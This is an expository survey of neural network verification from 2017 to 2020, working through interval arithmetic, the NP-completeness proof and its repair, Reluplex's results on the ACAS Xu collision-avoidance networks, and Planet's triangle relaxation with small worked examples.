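# From Reluplex to Bound-Propagation Verifiers: Neural Network Verification, 2017 to 2020

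## The question a neural network verifier answers

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a given region. Testing can cover only finitely many inputs, so a network that passes every test may still fail on an untested one. This problem became well known through image classifiers, where a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can change the predicted class. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. A proof of robustness has to rule out all such alterations, including those that no attack has found.

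Between 2017 and 2020, the leading verification tools changed their basic method. The earlier tools divide the problem into cases and pass each case to a solver. The later ones propagate linear bounds through the network layer by layer, which is much faster but can end without an answer. The method changed partly because the problem, though easy to state, is very hard to solve in the worst case.

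### Networks, queries and guarantees

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation. In the networks covered here, each hidden neuron then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x). The output of hidden layer i is therefore V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where W_i holds the weights and B_i the biases. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. For example, a hidden neuron with one input, weight 2 and bias −1 has pre-activation 5 at input 3, so it outputs 5 and its ReLU is active. At input 0 its pre-activation is −1, so it outputs 0 and its ReLU is inactive. Once the phase of every ReLU (active or inactive) is known, the network reduces to a single linear function of its input.

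A query consists of a network, an input region and a condition on the output. The verifier must prove that the condition holds throughout the region or refute it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) includes a query about a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The input region covers cases where the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and the condition is that the network's score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.

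Robustness queries are the most common kind for image classifiers. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines a network as robust at an input x* for a distance ε if every x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε receives the same label as x*. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. With ε = 20 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the threshold in the paper's experiments, each pixel value can change by up to 20 levels independently of the others, so the input region is a box with one dimension per pixel value. The output condition is that the original class keeps the highest score. A verifier checks this condition for one ε at a time, and a binary search over ε approximates the distance at which robustness first fails.

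Many different conditions can be written in the same form. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) add a final layer to the network that computes a single number, the margin by which the condition holds. For the condition "class 3 scores higher than class 5", the margin is the first score minus the second. If the smallest margin over the region is positive, the property is true. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. Verification therefore requires finding only the sign of one function's minimum over a box.

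A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that replies "unknown" to every query is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that checks every combination of ReLU phases is complete, even if it takes too long to be practical. Urban and Miné (2021) note in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that the soundness of complete neural network verifiers generally applies to real-number arithmetic. A computer running the network rounds its results, so its outputs can differ from those covered by the proof.

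### What the solvers can do

The early verifiers build on general solvers. Linear programming finds real numbers that minimise a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. It can be done in polynomial time, and the simplex method, the standard tool, is fast in practice. But linear inequalities alone cannot express a ReLU, y = max(0, x). If two points satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does every point on the segment between them. The pairs (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy the ReLU equation, but their midpoint (0, 1/2) does not.

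A SAT solver determines whether some assignment of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends this to formulas that can contain statements such as x ≥ 0, connected by "and", "or" and "not". The SAT solver chooses which statements to treat as true, a second solver checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together, and the SAT solver backtracks if they cannot. A ReLU with input x and output y can be written as "either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0".

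### A network with two hidden neurons

Bunel and colleagues explain several methods on a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2, and it computes

- a = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- b = ReLU(−x1 − x2)
- y = −a − b

The query asks for a proof that y is always greater than −5.

The two hidden neurons have opposite pre-activations, so at most one of them is positive at any input. The sum of their outputs, a + b, is therefore |x1 + x2|, and y = −|x1 + x2|. On the square of permitted inputs, |x1 + x2| is largest at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), where it equals 4. The true minimum of y is therefore −4, and the property holds with a margin of 1.

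Interval arithmetic is the least computationally demanding way to look for a proof. It stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies every positive weight by the lower bound of its input and every negative weight by the upper bound, then adds the products and the bias. For the upper bound, it swaps the two input bounds. For a ReLU, it applies max(0, x) to both ends of the interval.

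| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−4, 4] | [−4, 4] |
| a | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| −x1 − x2 | [−4, 4] | [−4, 4] |
| b | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| y = −a − b | [−8, 0] | [−4, 0] |

The bound of −8 is below −5, so it doesn't prove the property, and it doesn't refute the property either because no input produces −8. An output of −8 would require a and b to both equal 4, which means x1 + x2 would have to be 4 and −4 at the same time. Every interval before the last row is exact. The last one is too wide because the method adds a and b as though they could vary independently. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from this overly wide interval and widen it further.

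Interval arithmetic is a relaxation, meaning that it replaces the set of true behaviours with a larger set that is easier to handle. The method is sound because a proof over the larger set also holds for the smaller one. It is incomplete because the extra points can violate a property that the network satisfies, as they do here, and the proof then fails. Much of the later progress came from relaxations that add fewer points, such as the triangle relaxation, which confines each ReLU's input-output pairs to a triangle.

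Splitting into cases also makes the proof work. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, b is zero and a lies between 0 and 4, so the same interval rules give y ≥ −4. The case x1 + x2 ≤ 0 is symmetric. Applying these crude rules to each case proves what a single calculation could not, but it takes two calculations.

### Why the problem is hard

Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, meaning that the lower bound on the pre-activation is negative and the upper bound is positive, so the bounds alone do not determine the phase. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of possible phase patterns, so n of them give up to 2^n. Each pattern leaves an ordinary linear program, but the collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues each have 300 ReLUs, which allows up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

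Most patterns may be impossible. In the small example only two of the four matter, because the two neurons can share a phase only on the line x1 + x2 = 0. Even so, there is reason to doubt that any algorithm can always search the patterns quickly. Katz and colleagues show in an appendix to *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

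The hardness half of their proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals by "or"; a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses together. Katz and colleagues give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute a negation as 1 − x. For each clause they build a small piece of network, a gadget, that computes

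1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

where q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the three literals. If all three are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the gadget returns 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number, returns 0, and the gadget returns exactly 1. The ReLU does the essential work here, since a plain sum would count a clause with three true literals three times. A last neuron adds up the gadgets. For a formula of m clauses the query asks whether the output can equal m, and it can do so only if every clause is satisfied. The network grows in step with the formula, so a fast verifier would be a fast 3-SAT solver.

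The proof also needs every input to be 0 or 1, but network inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints can confine an input to the interval from 0 to 1 without forcing it to either end. Katz and colleagues therefore add a gadget for each input that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and they require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claim that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, show that this is wrong. At x = 2ε, for example, the gadget returns 0, which passes, and so does every other x from 0 to 1. As a result, the query in the printed proof has a solution whether or not the formula is satisfiable. If every input is 1/2, then each literal is 1/2, each clause sums to 3/2, and each clause gadget returns 1, as the query requires.

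Sälzer and Lange repair this half by requiring max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2 to equal zero. The expression equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this half differently in an extended version of their paper.

The other half of the proof, membership in NP, has a subtler gap. Katz and colleagues use the counterexample itself as the certificate, which can be checked by running it through the network. But they don't show that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phase pattern, which needs one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving one linear program. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also derives the missing bound on digits from a standard result about linear programs with rational coefficients, so the 2017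 theorem was right.

The repaired proof also identifies more exactly what makes the problem hard. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has, because the number of phase patterns is also bounded. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, as Sälzer and Lange prove for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. They separately prove hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive and one negative).

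NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not determine how a verifier will perform on a particular network. Katz and colleagues point out that SAT and SMT solvers often do well on problems that are equally hard in the worst case.

### Verification before 2017

Bunel and colleagues trace neural network verification to Zakrzewski, who in 2001 proposed a method for simple networks with one hidden layer, while Urban and Miné trace it to Pulina and Tacchella's work from 2010. Pulina and Tacchella studied networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped curves. They replaced each curve with linear pieces over a chosen number of intervals and gave the resulting formula to an SMT solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the true network, they refined the pieces and tried again. Their first case study used a network with three hidden neurons. Urban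 and Miné report that a tenfold gain in precision made the formula a hundred times larger. A 2012 follow-up that compared several SMT solvers reached at most 20 hidden neurons.

Bastani and colleagues avoided the case analysis, which let them work with far larger networks, including a 23-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Given an input, they record the phase of every ReLU there, restrict the search to the region where all those phases stay the same, and look for the nearest adversarial example by linear programming. They call this a convex restriction and describe it as in some sense the opposite of a relaxation. Any adversarial example the search finds is genuine, but failure to find one does not rule out adversarial examples outside the region. In the small network, a search from (1, 1) covers only the half of the square where x1 + x2 ≥ 0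 and finds the minimum −4, which is correct because of symmetry. If the output is changed to y = −a − 2b, the same search still returns −4, but the true minimum is −8. The restriction is reasonable for Bastani and colleagues' purpose, which was to estimate robustness better than attacks did, but it fails as a proof method.

Huang and colleagues, in a 2016 preprint, aimed at proof. They replaced the infinite neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points, checked that all the points received the same label, and used an SMT solver to help carry the constraints through the network layer by layer. The method works with any activation function, and they ran it on networks for ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs. According to Urban and Miné, it sometimes found adversarial examples within seconds, but verification took too much computation to be practical for large images. Katz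 and colleagues also objected to the guarantee, because a "robust" verdict holds only if the finite set represents the whole neighbourhood, and an adversarial example could lie between the points. In their 2017 comparison of verifiers, Bunel and colleagues left out Pulina and Tacchella's approach because over-approximation can leave a property undecided, Bastani's because it stays within one linear region, and Huang's because it examines a limited set of perturbations.

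## Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, methods that sought a proof over a continuous region of inputs had handled networks with up to about 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, using an algorithm they named Reluplex, for "ReLU with simplex". The networks came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Two of Katz's co-authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped build them.

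### A lookup table turned into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. It gives an aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The designers calculated a score for each advisory in advance and stored the scores in a lookup table. Even after they thinned the table by a factor of 180, it covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 GB.

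That is little for a modern computer but too much for certified aircraft hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, suggest that a version under 120 MB would fit on older equipment, avoiding the cost of certifying new equipment. Table size remained a problem after the prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still gives the size of the tables for horizontal manoeuvres as several gigabytes, and proposes a compression method that uses no neural network.

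In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a single network with seven inputs to reproduce the table. This first neural replacement needed 2.4 MB and chose a different best advisory from the table in about 2% of the situations. It still had fewer near-collisions than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with an estimated probability of 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 1.55 × 10⁻⁴. This is probably because the network's output varies smoothly, while the table rounds each situation to the nearest one it contains.

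The single network was about 50 times slower than a table lookup, and the system might have to evaluate it hundreds of times a second when many aircraft are nearby. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the table into 45 parts by two of its seven inputs, the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), and trained a separate small network on each part. Only one network runs in each situation, which made evaluation 3% faster than the table lookup. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, point out that the developers split the table for hardware reasons but also made verification easier.

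Each small network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores, one per advisory, and the lowest score marks the best advisory. Katz and colleagues report six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total for each network. Julian and colleagues report six layers of 45, or 270 in total, so they probably used slightly different versions.

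Because simulation cannot cover every situation, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy everywhere in a region. Properties 1 and 3 show the range:

| | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Intruder distant and much slower | Intruder directly ahead and approaching |
| Distance (feet) | At least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | Any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
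| Intruder's relative heading (radians) | Any | At least 3.10 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | At least 1,145 | At least 980 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | At most 60 | At least 960 |
| Required output | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
| Networks | All 45 | 42 |

A relative heading of π radians, about 3.14, means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. In the region of property 3, they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from passing or colliding. The three networks left out of property 3 cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation. In those cases, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

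### Repairing an assignment

Reluplex searches for a violation of the property. For the two-neuron network from the previous section, where y should always be greater than −5, it would look for an input with y ≤ −5.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, p for the pre-activation and a for the output. During the search, it can temporarily give them values that violate a = max(0, p), such as p = 0 and a = 3, and correct them later. This extends the approach of the simplex method, which lets variables temporarily violate their bounds.

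The network's linear equations go into a table called the tableau. Each equation gets an extra variable that must equal zero:

- e1 = p − x1 − x2
- e2 = q + x1 + x2
- e3 = y + a + b

The variables on the left are called basic, and the equations determine their values. The algorithm can set the non-basic variables on the right directly. Every variable also has bounds. x1 and x2 must stay between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 for p and q and 0 to 4 for a and b.

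The search uses two operations. An update changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones. A pivot solves one equation for a different variable, which swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the algorithm pivots it with a non-basic variable that can still change in the direction needed to correct it, then updates it to a permitted value. If no such variable exists, the constraints contradict each other and this part of the search ends.

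An easier query, whether y can be −3 or less, shows the steps. All variables start at zero, and one possible run goes as follows:

| Step | x1 | x2 | p | a | q | b | y | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is above −3 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | e3 is −3 |
| Pivot e3 with a, reset e3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | a is not ReLU(p) |
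| Repair the ReLU by updating p | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | e1 is 3 |
| Pivot in x1 and x2, reset e1 to 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | e2 is 3 |
| Pivot e2 with q, reset e2 to 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | None |

The input (2, 1) produces −3, and the algorithm found it without considering the phases of the ReLUs separately. A repair can change either variable in a pair. Here it raised p to match a, but it could also have lowered a to match p. If both variables are basic, Reluplex must pivot one of them first.

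### Why the original query needs a split

For y ≤ −5, the same procedure enters a loop. It first sets a to 5, which exceeds the bound of 4, so it lowers a to 4 and raises b to 1. Repairing the first ReLU sets p to 4 and both inputs to 2, which makes q equal to −4. The second ReLU should then output 0, but b is 1. If the algorithm sets b to 0, a has to return to 5, and lowering a to 4 again brings b back to 1.

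The cycle occurs because the linear part of the problem is a loose relaxation. It limits the output of an unstable ReLU to the range from 0 to u, where u is the upper bound on the pre-activation, but it does not connect the output to the pre-activation itself. Both a and b can therefore reach 4, and y can fall to −8, as in interval arithmetic, so the linear constraints alone cannot rule out y ≤ −5.

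Reluplex counts the repairs and repair pivots for each ReLU pair, and when the count reaches five it splits that ReLU into its two phases. Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment. Suppose it splits the second ReLU:

- If that ReLU is inactive, b is 0. Since a is at most 4, y is at least −4.
- If it is active, q is at least 0. Then p = −q is at most 0, so a is 0. Since b is at most 4, y is again at least −4.

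Both cases contradict y ≤ −5, so one split proves the property. The second case also fixes the phase of the first ReLU, so the algorithm does not have to split on it too.

An ordinary SMT encoding could require the solver to try every combination of ReLU phases. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two phases only if it is still violated after several repairs, so it often avoids the split. The limit on repairs also ensures that the search ends, provided the simplex steps follow a rule that prevents endless pivoting. In the worst case, Reluplex still has to split every ReLU.

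### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

While it searches, Reluplex also narrows the bounds on its variables by applying interval arithmetic to the equations in the tableau. Each pivot rearranges an equation, so Reluplex can use a limit on the output to restrict a hidden neuron, as well as working forward from the inputs.

In the small network, this makes even the single split unnecessary. When b becomes basic, its equation is b = e3 − y − a. Since e3 is 0, y is at most −5 and a is at most 4, b must be at least 1. The second ReLU is therefore active and q is at least 1. Then p is at most −1 and a is 0, so y is at least −4, which contradicts the query. The loose relaxation requires a split only when the bounds come from the inputs alone.

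Simplex programs usually tighten bounds sparingly because the calculation takes time. Katz and colleagues found the tightening worthwhile because it can settle a ReLU's phase, and the search then no longer has to split that ReLU. Their program tightened the bounds on the newly basic variable after every pivot, and used all the equations to tighten bounds once every few thousand pivots.

The program can also use bounds to detect an earlier wrong choice. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current combination of phases is impossible, and the program works out which split caused the conflict. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the program can discard the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their alternatives. SAT solvers have long used this technique, known as back-jumping.

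### Rounding and the strength of the proof

Katz and colleagues prove in an appendix that the abstract algorithm is sound and complete, assuming exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point numbers instead, because a query about a large network can require millions of pivots and exact fractions would make the computation at least ten times slower.

To limit the resulting errors, the program measured them after every 5,000 pivots. It put the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, recalculated the variables that had been basic at the start, and added up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilt the tableau from the original one. Rebuilding also uses floating-point arithmetic, but it needs far fewer pivots than the search had made, so less error accumulates. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

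Katz and colleagues state that these precautions do not guarantee soundness, so the program's "unsatisfiable" results are strong evidence rather than strict proofs. Counterexamples are easier to trust because anyone can run the input through the network and check the output.

### Comparison with general solvers

In the first experiment, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSAT) and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They arbitrarily chose two ACAS Xu networks and wrote eight queries, each to check whether a certain output could reach a given value. All eight queries had solutions. Each solver had four hours per query.

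| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040, 9,780 |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |

Reluplex clearly outperformed the other solvers, but on a narrow set of problems. Every query had a solution, so the experiment measured how quickly the solvers found one, a task well suited to Reluplex's method of repairing a nearly correct assignment. It did not test how the solvers compare at proving that no solution exists, which verification requires when a property is true. The SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic while Reluplex did not, so part of the difference comes from the arithmetic rather than the treatment of ReLUs.

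Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on all three queries it solved. Its logs showed that it finished quickly when it did not have to split cases and timed out when it did. Gurobi was probably at a disadvantage because the ReLU encoding used a very large constant instead of actual neuron bounds.

### The ten properties

The second experiment tested whether Reluplex could prove something useful. In the table, nesting depth is the largest number of splits active at once, averaged over the networks in each row, and times are row totals.

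| Property | Networks | Result | Time (seconds) | Nesting depth | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: limited score for "clear of conflict" | 41 | Holds | 394,517 | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| | 4 | Timeout | – | – | – |
| 2. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 1 | Holds | 463 | 55 | 88,388 |
| | 35 | Counterexample | 82,419 | 44 | 284,515 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds | 28,156 | 22 | 52,080 |
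| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds | 12,475 | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: strong right | 1 | Holds | 19,355 | 46 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 180,288 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 40,102 | 69 | 116,697 |
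| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | Holds | 99,634 | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 19,944 | 49 | 88,520 |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property, in about ten days of total computing time. Property 1 took an average of about 2 hours and 40 minutes per completed network, while property 3 took 11 minutes. This may be because property 3 restricts all five inputs to narrow ranges, whereas property 1 allows any value for both angles. Property 7, which ended in a timeout, covers the networks' whole input range.

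The table lists 88,388 splits in 463 seconds for the network on which property 2 holds. This rate is more than 40 times that of any other row, so either number may be a misprint.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault. After a weak-left advisory and with a large vertical separation, the network should have advised either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input where it advised neither. The lookup table's advisory for that input differed from the network's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The researchers judged the 35 counterexamples to property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

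Reluplex needed far fewer splits than the 2^300 phase patterns that 300 ReLUs allow in principle. For property 1, the completed networks needed about 37,000 splits each. Katz and colleagues report that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often determined the phases of all the others. The harder rows of the table reached average depths of 44 to 69, or 15% to 23% of the ReLUs, so 10% was not always enough. Even so, most of the reduction came from simple interval calculations on the tableau, an early sign that better bounds could replace much of the case analysis.

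Proving all ten properties would show that the networks give certain advisories, but not that those advisories prevent collisions. Katz and colleagues suggest combining Reluplex with earlier research on an ACAS X controller. That research had identified regions where collisions cannot occur.

### Robustness tests

Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five arbitrarily chosen inputs of one network, at five distances. The results for three of the inputs show the pattern (times in seconds):

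| Input | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | Counterexample, 135 | Counterexample, 239 | Counterexample, 24 | Robust, 609 | Robust, 57 |
| Point 3 | Robust, 863 | Robust, 436 | Robust, 99 | Robust, 53 | Robust, 1 |
| Point 5 | Robust, 14,560 | Robust, 4,344 | Robust, 1,331 | Robust, 221 | Robust, 6 |

Point 2 was also robust at every distance tested, and point 4 was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Julian and colleagues trained the networks on inputs rescaled to a range of one, so a distance of 0.1 probably means a tenth of an input's full range.

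Proofs became much slower as the region grew. At point 5, a tenfold increase in ε made the proof take more than 2,400 times as long. A larger region leaves more ReLUs unstable, so there are more candidates for splitting. At point 1, finding a counterexample at any of the three larger distances took less time than proving robustness at 0.025.

Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs produce similar scores. Checking this requires Reluplex to analyse two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is not limited to a small region. The check succeeded only on small networks.

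### Later uses of Reluplex

Later in 2017, some of the same researchers continued their work on robustness in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, which discusses several definitions and gives initial results for ACAS Xu. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) chose the regions to check by clustering about 2.7 million labelled ACAS Xu inputs, rather than drawing a box of arbitrary size around an input. Each cluster contained only inputs with the same correct advisory. They then used Reluplex to check whether one network gave that advisory throughout a cluster.

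They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours each. It proved 18 clusters safe against every wrong advisory and another nine safe against some, but timed out on the other advisories for those nine. It timed out on every advisory for three clusters and found inputs with a wrong advisory in six. These figures account for 36 of the 40 clusters. A more restricted search, designed with help from the network's developers, confirmed errors in four of the six. The developers agreed that the errors were real but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

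The same paper also tested Reluplex on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as greyscale images of 784 pixels each. In eight of the ten densest clusters, Reluplex found adversarial examples for every wrong digit. In each of the other two, the search failed only for the digit that the network ranked least likely. Finding errors in such a network is much easier than proving that none exist, so these results give little evidence of how well Reluplex could prove robustness for images.

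*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used Reluplex for a harder task on MNIST, finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network classify it as a particular wrong digit. Each search started from an adversarial example that an attack had found, and Reluplex looked for closer ones until it could show that none remained. The experiment covered ten images, two networks and two distance metrics. With nine wrong digits per image, each combination of network and metric required 90 searches, some of which timed out. A few months later, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reported solving this kind of MNIST problem two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

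## Planet: a SAT solver guided by a linear relaxation

Reluplex's relaxation gives the output of an unstable ReLU a constant upper limit, u, so both outputs in the two-neuron network could reach 4 at once. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced this constant with an upper limit that depends on the pre-activation. Ehlers's tool, Planet, builds a linear approximation of the whole network before it considers any cases. A SAT solver then searches through the ReLU phases, using the approximation to rule out some combinations early.

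### The triangle around one ReLU

Suppose the pre-activation x of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u. The graph of the ReLU's output y then consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (u, u). Linear inequalities that allow both segments must also allow the segment from (l, 0) to (u, u), and therefore the whole triangle with corners at these two points and the origin. Three linear inequalities describe this triangle exactly, so no linear relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter.

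Two sides of the triangle give the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The third side rises by u over a horizontal distance of u − l, which gives

y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l).

Reluplex uses the first two inequalities but replaces the third with y ≤ u. With bounds of −4 and 4, its region has an area of 24, compared with 8 for the triangle. The difference is greatest when x is −4, where Reluplex's relaxation allows any output from 0 to 4, while the triangle allows only the correct output, 0.

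In the two-neuron network, both pre-activations lie between −4 and 4, so the third inequality becomes

- a ≤ (x1 + x2 + 4) / 2
- b ≤ (−x1 − x2 + 4) / 2

Adding these cancels the inputs and leaves a + b ≤ 4. Since y = −a − b, y is at least −4, which proves that it is always greater than −5. Interval arithmetic gave −8 for the same bound, and Reluplex needed either a split or bounds derived from the query. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) also uses this network to illustrate Planet and reports that Planet finishes before the SAT search starts. However, the paper's printed lower bound of −3 for y cannot be right, because the input (2, 2) produces −4.

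The bound of −4 is exact, but the relaxation still allows values that the network cannot produce. At x1 = x2 = 0 it allows a and b to equal 2, although both are really 0. This does not loosen the bound here because the true minimum occurs where x1 + x2 is 4 or −4, and the triangles allow only the correct outputs at those ends.

### Choosing phases and learning from conflicts

Planet has to search when the triangles alone cannot prove a property. Suppose the network with the same two neurons outputs a and b separately, and we want to prove that they are never both at least 1. This is true because at most one of them is positive at any input, but the relaxation allows a = b = 2.

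The SAT solver has one Boolean variable for the phase of each ReLU. After it fixes some phases, Planet builds a linear program with exact constraints for those ReLUs: y = x and x ≥ 0 for an active one, y = 0 and x ≤ 0 for an inactive one. The other ReLUs keep their triangle relaxations. If this program has no solution, there is no counterexample with the fixed phases, whatever the phases of the other ReLUs. If it has a solution and every phase is fixed, the solution is a genuine counterexample.

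After a failed check, the SAT solver records a conflict clause, a rule that prevents it from trying the same combination again. One possible search for an input with a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 goes as follows:

| Phases chosen | Linear program | Conflict clause |
|---|---|---|
| a active | Has a solution | – |
| a active, b inactive | No solution | b must be active |
| a active, b active | No solution | a and b cannot both be active |
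| a inactive, b active | No solution | a must be active |

The three clauses contradict each other, so no counterexample exists.

The first clause could have excluded only the exact combination that failed, a active and b inactive. Planet finds the shorter clause by elastic filtering, a technique from linear programming. It lets a solution violate the phase constraints and minimises the total violation. It then makes the violated constraints strict and solves the program again, repeating until no solution remains. The strict constraints then conflict by themselves, so the clause needs to include only those.

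In the second row of the table, a solution can satisfy the constraints for an active a, for example with x1 + x2 = 1, but it must violate b = 0 because the query requires b to be at least 1. Making b = 0 strict leaves no solution, so the conflict does not depend on the phase of a.

Shorter clauses matter more in larger networks. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a clause that mentions k of them excludes 2^(300−k) phase patterns. Each phase that elastic filtering removes from a clause doubles the number of patterns that the clause excludes. Filtering requires solving at least one extra linear program per conflict.

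Planet can also avoid cases with less computation by inferring further phases from those already chosen. For instance, if the SAT solver makes a inactive, a neuron in the next layer with pre-activation a − 1 receives −1, so it must be inactive too. Ehlers compares this to unit propagation, in which a SAT solver sets every variable whose value follows from its earlier choices. Many of these inferences need only simple bound calculations, and each one leaves the SAT solver one fewer decision to make.

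### Tightening the bounds before the search

The triangle depends on l and u, so tighter bounds give a tighter relaxation. Planet computes initial bounds by interval arithmetic and uses them to construct the triangles. It then solves two linear programs for each neuron, one to minimise its value and one to maximise it. Planet replaces the old bounds wherever the new ones are tighter, and can then construct narrower triangles and repeat the process.

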